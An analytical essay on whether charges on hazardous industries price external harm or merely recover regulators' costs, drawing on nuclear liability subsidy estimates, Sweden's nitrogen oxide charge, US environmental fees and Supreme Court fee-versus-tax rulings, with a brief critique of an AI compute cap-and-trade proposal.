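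Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the probability of every level of accident damage by fitting a curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. From this curve they calculated that the expected damage above the liability limit was $60 million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to $7 billion in 1988. Heyes later gave their estimate as up to $33 million in 2001 dollars, which suggests that the original figures are in 1980s dollars.

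Heyes and Liston-Heyes found a mistake in that paper in their 1998 comment, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. The insurance covered the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it covered only accidents that did between $1 million and $160 million of damage in total. The premium therefore bought more cover than they had assumed, which implied that accidents were less likely. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) gives the corrected estimates as $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

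Even the corrected figures don't fit their inputs well. The official probability of an accident costing $10 billion or more was 8 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected harm from a $10 billion accident $8,000 a year. For the figure for costs above a $7 billion limit to reach $2.3 million, even after allowing for insurers' overheads, accidents costing $7 billion to $10 billion would have to happen about once in every 2,000 reactor-years, hundreds of times as often as costlier ones. The estimate therefore seems to depend much more on the insurance premium and the shape of the curve than on the official probability.

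Heyes acknowledges that the method assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a nuclear accident and has set the premium accordingly. He doesn't believe such a person exists, and he thinks the true subsidy could easily be ten times his own estimate.

Official estimates vary just as widely. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year in 2006 dollars, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office took accident probabilities from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage from a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. But it describes an accident that does $500 billion of damage 3 times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year, far less than $600,000. The office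 warned against treating its estimate as precise.

A fact sheet by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports two more official estimates of the subsidy. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, the federal audit agency, estimated that it was worth between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor in 2001 dollars. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, later put it at $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry in 1991 dollars, or about $28 million for each of the roughly 110 reactors then operating.

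| Estimate | Method | Per reactor-year | Roughly, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | Cost of extra insurance | $0.3m–$0.4m (2001 dollars) | $0.6m–$0.7m |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | Curve fitted to premiums and worst-case probability | $22m (1980s dollars) | $60m |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after 1988 | Same method, corrected | $2.3m (1980s dollars) | $6m |
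| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | Accident probabilities multiplied by damage | $0.6m (2006 dollars) | $1m |

Rothwell later rejected the idea that the act is a direct subsidy, according to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a blog post sympathetic to nuclear power. Without the act, an owner would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. Victims might then receive less than the act provides. This is a good point about compensation, but it doesn't remove the externality. Because owners can go bankrupt, unlimited liability wouldn't make them pay for the worst accidents either, which strengthens the case for charging them in advance.

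### Comparing the subsidy with the annual fee

The corrected estimate, roughly $6 million in 2026 dollars, is close to the annual fee of $5.554 million per reactor published in the Federal Register (2026). If the estimate were right, the fee would add about as much to the cost of running an average reactor as a charge for uninsured accident damage would. The fee might therefore discourage companies from building reactors to about the same extent.

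Even if the fee roughly matched the expected harm, it would cover only the regulatory work. A reactor that causes $5.5 million of regulatory work and $6 million of uncompensated expected harm costs other people about $11.5 million, so an owner who pays only the fee leaves the $6 million unpaid. The two amounts would also match only on average.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges the Fermi 2 and Nine Mile Point 1 reactors the same annual fee, but a charge based on expected accident harm could be very different for each. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the owners' modelled estimates of the most expensive accident at several reactors from licence renewal applications. At Fermi 2 in Michigan, that accident would cost people outside the plant $56.8 billion and had a yearly probability of about 7 in a million, giving an expected harm of $409,000 a year in 2019 dollars. At Nine Mile Point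 1, in rural New York State, the figures were $6.05 billion and about 3 in a million, or $19,000 a year. A charge based on these estimates would be more than 20 times as high for Fermi 2, although they leave out every lesser accident and liability already covers part of the damage.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants, such as power stations, paper mills and waste incinerators, for their measured emissions of nitrogen oxides. These gases damage people's lungs, acidify soil and overload water with nutrients. The charge began at 40 kronor per kilogram and later rose to 50 kronor. The IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge* dates the increase to 2008, but *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) dates it to 2006.

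Plants measure their emissions continuously, and an independent laboratory checks the equipment at least once a year. A plant that doesn't measure pays as though it released 900 kilograms of nitrogen oxides for every gigawatt-hour of fuel it burned, which gives most plants a strong reason to install monitors. Because monitoring was expensive, the charge at first applied only to about 200 plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. By 1997 the government had lowered the threshold to 25 gigawatt-hours, which brought in about 400 plants. That threshold still applies, according to the Swedish EPA's guidance for operators, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*. Some industries, including cement works and refineries, are exempt because reducing their emissions would cost too much.

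The government keeps less than 1% of the money to run the system and returns the rest to the plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce:

Net payment = (charge rate × plant's emissions) − (plant's share of energy × total charges)

In 2007 the average plant released 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. At 50 kronor a kilogram, a plant with that emission rate that produced 100 gigawatt-hours would pay 1.025 million kronor and, ignoring administrative costs, get the same amount back. A plant with the same output that released 150 kilograms per gigawatt-hour would pay 750,000 kronor and receive the same refund, gaining 275,000 kronor. One that released 300 kilograms per gigawatt-hour would lose 475,000 kronor.

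The refund hardly affects the incentive to cut emissions, because it depends on the energy a plant produces rather than its emissions. A small plant saves almost the full 50 kronor for each extra kilogram it cuts. A big owner saves slightly less, because cutting emissions shrinks the shared refund pool. The largest owner has never produced more than 12% of the energy, so even that owner would save at least 44 of the 50 kronor. The refund also made a high rate politically possible and protected large plants from competition with smaller ones that paid nothing.

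Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by half between 1992 and 2007, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year because the charge came to cover more plants and their energy output grew by 77%. At the 1992 emission rate, the plants would have emitted about 30,000 tonnes in 2007.

The charge probably caused much of the reduction in emissions, but not all of it. Sweden had already set emission limits for individual plants in 1988, though it soon became clear that they wouldn't achieve the reductions the government wanted. Monitoring also helped. A survey of 114 plants found that about a third of the reductions between 1992 and 1996 cost little or nothing, because operators adjusted how they burned fuel once they could see their emissions.

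Some firms also responded less than the theory predicts. A firm that minimised its costs would reduce emissions until removing another kilogram cost as much as the charge on it. At that point, chemical and food plants would have been emitting 100 kilograms per gigawatt-hour in 1996, but they were still emitting 235. Energy companies emitted slightly less than predicted. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that energy was a side issue for factories with more pressing concerns, while many power plants had public owners with environmental goals.

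Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge has the opposite weakness to a flat tax on tanker voyages. It makes each unit of energy cleaner but gives the average plant little reason to produce less, because the refund returns what that plant paid. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that this distortion made up only about 3% of the scheme's total cost of 25 to 40 kronor per kilogram avoided. The total also includes monitoring and the harm from other pollutants that increased when plants cut nitrogen oxides.

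The charge gives firms the incentives of an externality price, but its rate may be higher or lower than the marginal harm. Parliament adopted it as part of a plan to cut national emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1995. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner conclude that its benefits at least matched its costs, but this depends on assuming that each kilogram emitted does at least 40 kronor of harm.

### When an approximate price is better than none

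Critics of externality pricing object that nobody knows the marginal harm. Its supporters reply that charging nothing amounts to estimating the harm at zero, which is almost certainly less accurate than a rough estimate.

In a simple model, a charge can be well above or below the harm and still be better than no charge. Suppose each tonne of pollution does the same harm, *h*, and each further tonne costs steadily more to remove. The loss from setting the charge at *t* is then proportional to (*t* − *h*)². With no charge the loss is proportional to *h*², so any charge above zero and below 2*h* is an improvement, before counting the cost of administering it. Officials therefore only need to be confident that the harm is more than half the charge. If they are unsure, they can set the charge near the bottom of the credible range for the harm.

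That advice is less useful when the range is very wide. For a reactor in Ontario, Heyes and Liston-Heyes combined two probabilities of a worst-case accident with five estimates of its damage. The implied subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year in 1995 prices. A charge at the bottom of that range would be very unlikely to do harm, but it would offset almost none of the subsidy if the true figure were near the top. The charge could even make matters worse if legislators took it as a reason to relax safety rules.

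An approximate price also has to vary with what the firm does. If officials charged every reactor $6 million a year for its accident risk, the figure could be exactly right on average, but the charge would give no owner a reason to improve its cooling system. To fix this, officials would need to measure differences between plants, as Sweden does with its monitors, rather than do more research into the average harm.

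The simple model also fails when harm rises sharply past some threshold. If a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of waste but dies at 110, firms facing a charge that is slightly too low may dump enough to kill it, so a strict limit on the total is safer. A minimum containment standard serves the same purpose for a reactor.

Pricing one industry's harm can also increase total harm if its competitors pay nothing for theirs. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite an estimate that coal plants in Ontario imposed costs of 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour on other people, even with equipment to clean their smoke. The subsidy was below 1 cent in most of the paper's nuclear scenarios. A charge on reactors alone might therefore move customers to a more harmful source of power, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes are careful not to recommend such a charge.

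Officials can correct a poor estimate of the harm from everyday pollution because they see each year how much firms emit and what it costs them to stop, but rare accidents give officials few chances to do this. In the US nuclear accident models that Arceneaux and colleagues collected, the costliest accident would do $56.8 billion of damage. The researchers don't expect an American accident on the scale of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which did about $200 billion of damage, but they accept that the models are uncertain enough for damage to exceed the liability limit. A charge based on those models could be wrong for decades before an accident revealed the error.

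## Charges that combine the two, and why they are confused

Some people take a position between the two views and think a firm should pay whatever the public spends because of its hazard, including clean-up and medical treatment as well as inspectors' salaries. They reason that officials know what the government spent last year on monitoring a river or cleaning up a spill, but may take decades to learn how badly they misjudged the harm of a nuclear accident.

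Suppose a chemical leak would do $10 million of harm if nobody dealt with it. The government spends $3 million on a clean-up that reduces the harm to $2 million. On the intermediate view, the firm owes $3 million. An externality price would be $5 million, because other people bear both the $3 million cost of the clean-up and the $2 million of harm that remains.

The intermediate view is more practical because the $3 million appears on invoices that an auditor can check, while the $2 million is an estimate that the firm will dispute. But under this view, the firm's bill depends on how much cleanup the government chooses to do. If the government left the chemicals in the ground, the firm would owe nothing, even though the harm would be $10 million.

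### What US environmental charges recover

*Externalities as the status quo* (Zupko, 2022) argues that most US federal environmental charges follow the intermediate view, accepting pollution as given and recovering the government's cost of dealing with it. The tax on coal is an example. Coal dust gives some miners black lung, a disabling disease, and mining companies must insure themselves to pay the benefits. If the responsible company has gone bankrupt, a federal fund supported by the coal tax pays instead. In 2020 the tax was $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and 55 cents a ton for coal from surface mines, capped at 4.4% of the sale price.

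Zupko examined 15 federal taxes and fees and asked two things about each: whether it fell on a specific activity, and whether the government spent the proceeds on an environmental purpose. Six passed both tests. Besides the coal tax, they were:

- taxes on petroleum and chemicals for Superfund, which cleans up hazardous waste sites
- a fuel tax for dealing with leaking underground tanks
- a tax on oil for responding to spills
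- the fee that reactor owners paid for nuclear waste disposal
- the fees that chemical companies pay the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Toxic Substances Control Act

He gives three reasons for thinking that none of the six is Pigouvian. First, the rates are too low to change much. In its first year, the Superfund tax on petroleum was 0.79 cents on a barrel that cost about $35. Second, the government collects most of the charges before any damage occurs, so he thinks they don't discourage the underlying activity. Third, none sets a policy target and charges firms a higher rate the further they are from meeting it.

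Zupko finds that structure in two other taxes. One applies to cars that travel less than 22.5 miles on a gallon of fuel, and rises as fuel economy gets worse. The other applied to chemicals that damage the ozone layer, at a base rate multiplied by a factor for how much ozone each chemical destroys. The ozone tax is closer to an externality price, because a chemical that did twice the damage was taxed at twice the rate. But he calls both taxes Pigouvian because they push firms towards a goal, and doesn't try to show that either rate equalled the harm.

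His conclusion is right about most of the six, but his argument from timing is weak. Any charge for the risk of an accident has to come before the accident, and it can still reward precautions, such as hiring a tug for the tanker. The oil spill tax doesn't reward them, because it is nine cents a barrel however safe the ship is.

Zupko also suggests that Pigouvian reasoning would favour eliminating nuclear power plants, since they inevitably produce waste. But a charge equal to the harm would close only the plants whose electricity is worth less than its full cost.

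His test for how the government uses the money also affects the result, because it excludes charges that go into general funds. It excluded both taxes he considers Pigouvian, so the six charges that remained were more likely to be cost recovery from the start.

### Regulation as a cost the firm imposes

In economic terms, the time a regulator's staff spend on a hazardous plant is itself a cost to the public, so a full price for the hazard would include it.

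Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, worked out how a tax on a harmful activity should change when the tax costs money to run. They had in mind the cost of monitoring the activity, processing forms and settling disputes, but much of their reasoning also applies to the cost of regulation in general.

In their model, each unit of activity does harm *e*, and the government spends a fixed amount *a* on every firm it taxes. If *a* were zero, the best tax per unit, *t*, would equal *e*. When *a* is positive, a slightly higher tax drives out firms that gain very little from the activity and saves the government *a* for each one. It also makes the remaining firms do less than they should. The best tax balances these effects:

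*t* = *e* + *a* × (number of firms that leave ÷ activity that the remaining firms give up)

Both quantities in the brackets are responses to the same small increase in the tax. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, the harm is $5 a unit, and the best tax is $5.56 if the government spends $10 on each firm and $9.88 if it spends $50. In the simplest case, where a firm can carry out either one unit of the activity or none, the best tax is *e* + *a*.

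If firms bear the fixed cost themselves, the best tax goes back to $5, because they already take that cost into account when they decide whether to operate, and the tax only has to reflect the harm. A government could achieve the same result by charging each firm a fixed fee of *a* as well as a tax of *e* per unit. A cost-recovery fee and an externality price can therefore be used together.

Administrative costs that grow with the amount of tax collected are harder to deal with. If the government spends 50 cents to collect each dollar, the best tax on the same $5 harm could be $6.67 or $1.09, depending on how strongly firms respond. If firms bear that cost, the best tax in the example is $4. Officials therefore can't always add the administrative cost to the harm.

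Besides expected harm, the full price includes only the regulatory spending that a particular firm causes, which may be much less than its share of the regulator's budget. The three invented plants share a $30 million regulator, and each imposes $20 million of expected harm. If closing one plant would cut the budget to $24 million, that plant causes $6 million of regulatory spending. Its full price is therefore $26 million, and charging it an equal share of the whole budget instead would overcharge it by $4 million. The $20 million must include only the harm that remains after inspection. Otherwise, the plant would pay for both the inspections and the harm they prevented.

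### Four mixed charges

Some existing charges appear to combine the two kinds. The four questions about a charge's total, base, incentive and use separate them fairly well.

| Charge and rate | What sets the total | Charge base | Does a safer firm pay less? | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act permit fee: federal benchmark of $65.38 a ton to August 2026 | Cost of the permit programme | Usually tons emitted | Yes, but the rate may then rise for everyone | Permit programme only |
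| Nuclear Waste Fund fee: zero since May 2014, previously 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Expected cost of disposal | Electricity sold | No | Disposing of spent fuel |
| Bank deposit insurance premium: 5 to 32 cents per $100 under the 2023 schedule | What the insurance fund needs | Liabilities, weighted by risk | Yes | Protecting depositors and running the insurer |
| Low-level waste surcharge: $3.258 million in total for fiscal 2026 | Regulator's budget for this work | Waste volume for each class of licensee | Hardly at all | Work on low-level waste |

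#### Clean Air Act permits

The Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires large polluters to pay enough in permit fees to cover the reasonable costs of the state's permit programme. These fees look most like a price on harm because many states charge them by the ton of pollution. The Act's benchmark of $25 a ton is a way to check that a state collects enough. The EPA raises the benchmark with consumer prices, and *Calculation of the Part 70 Presumptive Minimum Fee* (Sugerik, 2025) puts it at $65.38 for the year to August 2026.

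The federal rule, eCFR's *Fee determination and certification*, lets states use application fees, hourly fees or any other basis that raises enough money, instead of charging by the ton. States may spend the required fees only on the permit programme. For greenhouse gases, the rule adjusts the benchmark by staff hours instead of tons, allowing 43 hours for checking an initial application, 7 for a modification and 10 for a renewal.

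Rhode Island's calculation shows how the budget produces a price per ton. In Rhode Island DEM's *Fixed Fees and Dollar per Ton Fees for FY2027 Preliminary Determination* (2026), the state needs $651,183 from 23 polluters. The larger ones emit 2,058.56 tons between them, and each of the two smallest pays as though it emitted 10 tons:

$651,183 ÷ (2,058.56 + 20) = $313.29 a ton

If the larger polluters all halved their emissions, Rhode Island's rate would rise to about $621 a ton and the state would collect the same total. West Virginia also divides the costs left after other income by tons emitted, but it spreads them over 103,181 tons. West Virginia DEP's *Title V Operating Fee for FY2026* (2025) gives a rate of $30.64 a ton, about a tenth of Rhode Island's. A ton of soot may well do more harm in densely populated Rhode Island, but neither formula accounts for that.

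The largest polluters may have no incentive to make further cuts. The federal benchmark lets states ignore a plant's emissions of any one pollutant above 4,000 tons a year. Iowa's Department of Natural Resources has charged $72 a ton since July 2026, but only on the first 4,000 tons of each pollutant. A plant that emits 5,000 tons of sulphur dioxide therefore owes $288,000 for those emissions, and would owe the same if it cut them to 4,000 tons.

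These rates are far below official estimates of the damage. EPA's *Sector-based PM2.5 and Ozone Benefit Per Ton Estimates* puts the health benefit of cutting power plant emissions in 2025 at $57,000 per ton of sulphur dioxide and $113,000 per ton of fine particles, in 2016 dollars. Even without adjusting for inflation, the sulphur dioxide figure is about 870 times the $65.38 benchmark.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in new rules, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency said its earlier methods gave a false sense of precision, a claim that Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes. But uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the sulphur dioxide estimate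 were 100 times too high, the harm would still be $570 a ton, almost nine times the benchmark.

#### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Congress created the Nuclear Waste Fund in 1982 so that the companies producing spent fuel would pay to dispose of it, as the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* explains. They paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, so a reactor that sold 8 billion kilowatt-hours in a year owed $8 million. The department could change the rate if the income looked too low or too high for the cost of disposal.

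This charge fits the intermediate view almost exactly. It went well beyond the cost of regulating reactors, but it covered the government's spending on the waste rather than the harm the waste might do. Electricity is also an imperfect base for the charge. As Fullerton (2001) notes, a Pigouvian tax applies to the pollutant itself rather than to output. A reactor that used its fuel more efficiently would leave less waste for the same electricity, but its owner would pay the same fee.

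The way the fee ended makes its purpose clearer. After the Obama administration gave up on the planned disposal site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a federal court ordered an end to the fee in 2013 because the Department of Energy couldn't assess the cost of disposal without knowing where the waste would go. The department stopped collecting the fee on 16 May 2014, the date of Tubb's commentary, *DOE Can't Collect Fees for Not Managing Nuclear Waste* (2014).

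Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), a notice of a congressional hearing, puts the national total of spent nuclear fuel at over 99,000 tons, stored at 75 sites and growing by about 2,000 tons a year. At that rate, reactors have produced roughly 25,000 tons since the fee ended. A charge for the harm would have continued, because the fuel was still dangerous after the government lost its plan for burying it.

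The fund keeps growing. By the end of fiscal 2025 it had received $21.8 billion from commercial generators, and interest and other gains had added $37.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. There is no disposal plan yet, so it isn't clear whether that is enough.

#### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks against bank failure and charges the banks premiums. Each bank's premium is its assets minus its tangible equity, multiplied by a rate that depends on supervisors' ratings and the bank's finances. The schedule that took effect in January 2023 set basic rates of 5 to 32 cents a year per $100 of this base, before certain adjustments. A bank with a $10 billion base would owe between $5 million and $32 million a year at those rates.

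These premiums come closest of the four to pricing expected harm, because a bank that becomes safer can pay a lower rate. But they cover the insurer's losses, not the wider damage a bank's failure can do to local businesses or to confidence in other banks.

The fund's balance also affects what banks pay. For about a decade before 2007, most banks paid nothing because the fund had reached its legal target. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC recovered the cost of protecting their uninsured depositors through a special charge on other banks, mostly large ones, which had not caused the losses.

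#### Low-level radioactive waste

States, rather than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulate the four US sites that accept low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing, tools and filters. The commission still does general work on this waste, and it recovers the $3.258 million cost from the licensees that produce it. It divides the cost among classes of licensee by the volume they send for disposal. Power reactors owe 91.4%, fuel factories 6.8% and other users of radioactive materials 1.8%.

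The total fell from about $3.8 million in fiscal 2025, mainly because staff had resigned and the budget for this work was smaller. The volume of waste affects only how the classes share the bill. Reactor owners split their class's share equally, at about $31,000 for each reactor. If an average reactor stopped producing low-level waste, the class's share would fall only slightly, and the reactor's owner would save roughly $30 a year.

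### How the confusion arises

The same company often pays both kinds of charge, under similar names. Before 2014, a reactor owner paid the government an annual fee for regulation, an indemnity fee for accident cover and a waste fee for disposal. Zupko finds that writers use "green fees", "green taxes" and "environmental charges" almost interchangeably. The OECD defines "tax" and "fee" without mentioning harm. A tax is a compulsory payment that brings nothing specific in return, and a fee is a payment roughly in proportion to a service.

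A charge base that tracks the hazard is more misleading than the charge's name, because it creates a real incentive. A factory in Rhode Island saves money by polluting less, and its bill would not show that a budget determines the rate.

The slogan "polluter pays" adds to the confusion because it leaves open what the polluter should pay for. It fits a permit fee, a clean-up tax and a charge for every death that soot causes, although the bills could differ by a factor of hundreds. Zupko uses the principle to mean recovering the government's costs. He wrote his paper to separate the two purposes, but he begins it by describing an ideal environmental charge as one that both recovers the costs of an externality and reduces the activity that causes it.

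The slogan, unlike cost recovery alone, explains why supporters of the intermediate view care about who pays even when the charge is too small to change anyone's behaviour. The economist Don Fullerton pointed out in 1996 that a government that wanted only the money could raise it more cheaply through one small, broad tax. Congress tried this for Superfund with a 0.12% tax on corporate income above $2 million, which supplied 28.4% of the programme's revenue from 1991 to 1995. Critics objected that companies that had polluted nothing were paying for those that had.

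Any cost discourages an activity a little, including wages and rent, which aren't usually considered prices on harm. Some legal scholars argue that environmental charges can act as Pigouvian taxes even if legislators didn't design them that way, and they are right in this weak sense. But a charge's effect on behaviour isn't enough to identify its purpose. Fullerton thought the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals was meant to capture the extra profits companies would make as the chemicals became scarce, yet buyers responded much as Pigou's theory would predict.

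Finally, governments that want to discourage a hazard may have legal reasons to describe the charge as a fee that pays for a programme. Only Congress can impose a federal tax, but it can authorise agencies to set fees that recover the cost of their services. State laws may also make new taxes harder to pass. This was part of the dispute over the charge on paint makers, which California defended as a fee.

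### User fees in "AI Cap-and-Trade"

The same confusion appears in writing about AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits that would reward companies for using less computation. It first reviews other ways to encourage efficiency, and describes user fees as similar to Pigouvian taxes. Its examples are higher sales taxes on sugar and alcohol, and taxes on air traffic that pay for reducing noise.

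Sugar and alcohol taxes don't pay for a service to the buyer, and their total doesn't have to match any regulator's budget. They are much closer to externality prices, at least where drinking harms other people. The air traffic taxes fit the intermediate view, because they recover public spending on a nuisance. Neither kind of tax resembles the user fees US regulators charge to review applications and inspect plants.

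Bornstein and Bedi also include a "token tax" among user fees. It would apply to the tokens, or pieces of text produced by a language model, that companies sell. Bornstein and Bedi consider it promising because it would penalise wasteful use. The tax would give customers a reason to ask for shorter answers, but a company that halved its electricity use per token would owe as much as before. Bornstein and Bedi make a similar objection to an electricity tax on data centres, which would charge those running on clean power as much as those burning coal.

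The paper's argument for tradable permits doesn't depend on its use of the term "user fee", but the term could mislead someone reading an AI bill. Having learned from the paper that user fees encourage efficiency, they might expect a fee on AI developers to make models safer or cleaner, when it may only split the cost of running an agency among the developers.

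## What the law lets an agency charge

Economists can classify a charge by what sets its total, but judges usually have to decide whether it is a fee or a tax. That decision can determine who may impose the charge, how many votes it needs and how large it may be.

Federal revenue bills must begin in the House of Representatives, and an agency can collect money only if a statute allows it. Bishop-Henchman, in *How Is the Money Used?*, counts sixteen states where raising a tax takes more than a simple majority. Fees are usually exempt from such limits on taxes, but they must stay close to the cost of a service or its benefit to the payer, while a legislature can set a tax at any level that wins enough votes.

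An externality price doesn't fit either category well. Bishop-Henchman of the Tax Foundation, which files court briefs in favour of limits on taxes, counts Pigouvian charges as taxes on the grounds that their main purpose is to raise revenue. But such a charge can succeed without raising any money.

Scharff (2021), in *Green Fees*, uses rubbish collection to illustrate the difficulty. A town that charges households to haul away their rubbish is selling them a service. If it also charges them for the pollution from its incinerator, they get only permission to cause harm for the extra money.

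### Fees and the value to the payer

The 1952 act behind the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's service fees applies to federal agencies generally. An agency setting a fee under it considers the cost to the government, the "value to the recipient", the "public policy or interest served" and other relevant facts. Two Supreme Court decisions on 4 March 1974 made it very hard to argue that the reference to public policy lets an agency charge more for activities that hurt people.

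In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), a trade association challenged an annual fee of 30 cents per cable subscriber. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had estimated that overseeing cable systems cost it $1,145,400 a year, and the fee would bring in almost exactly that much. Subscribers paid about $5 a month, so the fee would take about 0.5% of a typical system's subscription income. The FCC concluded that the fee roughly matched the value of its regulation to the companies.

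The Court told the FCC to reconsider. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that someone who pays a fee gets a benefit that other members of society don't share, such as permission to run a broadcast station. Much of the FCC's work protected the public, so a fee that recovered the whole cost would make cable companies pay for other people's benefits. Douglas took "value to the recipient" as the proper measure of the fee. The Court read the act narrowly to avoid the constitutional question of whether Congress could have given the agency a wider power.

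In a passage that bears directly on externality pricing, Douglas accepted that lawmakers may set a heavy charge to discourage an activity, but he described such charges as being in the nature of taxes, which Congress traditionally levies itself.

The companion case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1974), concerned a charge much like a modern annual fee. The Federal Power Commission added up the cost of regulating electric utilities, subtracted its filing fees and divided the rest among the companies in proportion to their wholesale sales. The total was $5 million, or 0.024% of their gross revenue. The commission argued that its regulation had created a healthy economic climate that benefited every company.

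That argument failed because some of the companies had no business before the commission that year. The Court held that the 1952 act lets an agency charge an identifiable recipient for a measurable amount of service that gives the recipient a special benefit. The company doesn't always have to ask for the service. For example, if a new accounting system helped the companies that had to adopt it, the agency could charge them for it.

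The same reasoning put the Atomic Energy Commission's early annual fees at risk. The Court noted that the commission was charging at least $20,000 a year for each power reactor under the same act, and expected to collect about $7 million from all its annual fees in fiscal 1974.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing separately, agreed that Congress hadn't meant the act to cover annual charges on whole industries. But he thought Congress could authorise such charges, and he called the majority's distinctions between fees and taxes "metaphysical".

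These decisions make it hard for an agency to use the 1952 act to price risk. Suppose it charged one of the three invented plants $20 million for its expected harm. The licence might well be worth $20 million to the plant's owner, but that value depends on the plant's profits. A fee based on it would be lower for a dangerous plant that made little money than for a safe one that made a lot. The agency would also have trouble explaining why a charge meant to discourage risk wasn't the kind of assessment that Douglas had reserved for Congress.

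### When Congress authorises more

Congress began writing broader fee statutes in the 1980s. The 1985 budget act that led to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual fees also required the Department of Transportation to recover the cost of its pipeline safety programmes from pipeline operators. The department could base the fees on miles of pipe, the volume carried over those miles, revenue or some combination, but it could not collect more than 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the work.

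The department chose to base the fee on pipeline miles, as the main trade associations had recommended. When it considered changes for the following year, about a third of commenters objected and argued for taking volume into account. The department replied that a long, narrow pipeline needs at least as much enforcement work as a shorter, wide one. The fee divided up the department's own costs, so it didn't reflect the larger spills that a wide pipeline can cause.

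Operators of hazardous liquid pipelines owed $6.41 a mile for fiscal 1986. Mid-America Pipeline's bill, for 8,272 miles, was $53,023.52. The company paid under protest and sued, arguing that the fee was really a tax and that Congress could delegate its taxing power, if at all, only with much stricter instructions than it gives agencies on other subjects.

In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that let the Department of Transportation charge pipeline operators fees. When Congress delegates any power, it must give the agency standards clear enough for a court to check whether the agency followed them. The pipeline statute easily met this test because Congress had specified who would pay, what the money was for, how to divide the charges and how much the department could collect. The same test applies to taxes, so the Court didn't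 need to decide whether the pipeline charge was one.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion interprets the 1974 decisions as requiring Congress to indicate clearly when it wants an agency to charge companies for administrative costs that don't directly benefit them.

*Skinner* mattered well beyond pipelines. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* reported that a ruling the other way could have threatened up to $22 billion in fees at agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The headline misstates the holding, since the Court left open whether the fees were taxes. The Justice Department (1988) described a parallel challenge to the nuclear fee statute, in which opponents sought to limit the statute to services of direct value to identifiable beneficiaries. *Skinner* greatly weakened that argument.

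*Skinner* changes nothing for an agency without a clear statute. Such an agency still can't charge a plant for regulation that mainly protects the neighbours, and a charge for the risk those neighbours still bear is even less like payment for a service to the plant. But the decision helps if Congress wants to price risk, because the Constitution doesn't stop Congress from letting an agency set the charge merely because the charge is a tax.

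### A fee meant to discourage

Three years later, a federal appeals court described fees much more broadly. Puerto Rico's Public Service Commission had charged a private mobile phone company 3% of its gross revenue, while the company's government-owned competitor paid nothing. The company sued in federal court. Federal judges generally can't block Puerto Rico's taxes if its own courts offer an adequate remedy, so the commission argued that its "periodic fee" was a tax.

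The First Circuit rejected this in *San Juan Cellular Telephone Company v. Public Service Commission of Puerto Rico* (1992). Chief Judge Stephen Breyer described a spectrum from the classic tax, which a legislature imposes on many or all citizens and spends on the whole community, to the classic regulatory fee, which an agency imposes on the firms it regulates. Breyer wrote that such a fee may help pay for regulation, but may also deliberately make some conduct more expensive.

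The 3% charge was closer to a fee than a tax because the agency imposed it, kept the money in a special fund and spent it on regulatory work. Unspent money would go into Puerto Rico's general fund after five years, but the court saw no sign that the amount would be large. Breyer contrasted the charge with a Connecticut truck registration charge that another court had classed as a tax, which raised $10 million to cover regulatory costs of $90,000.

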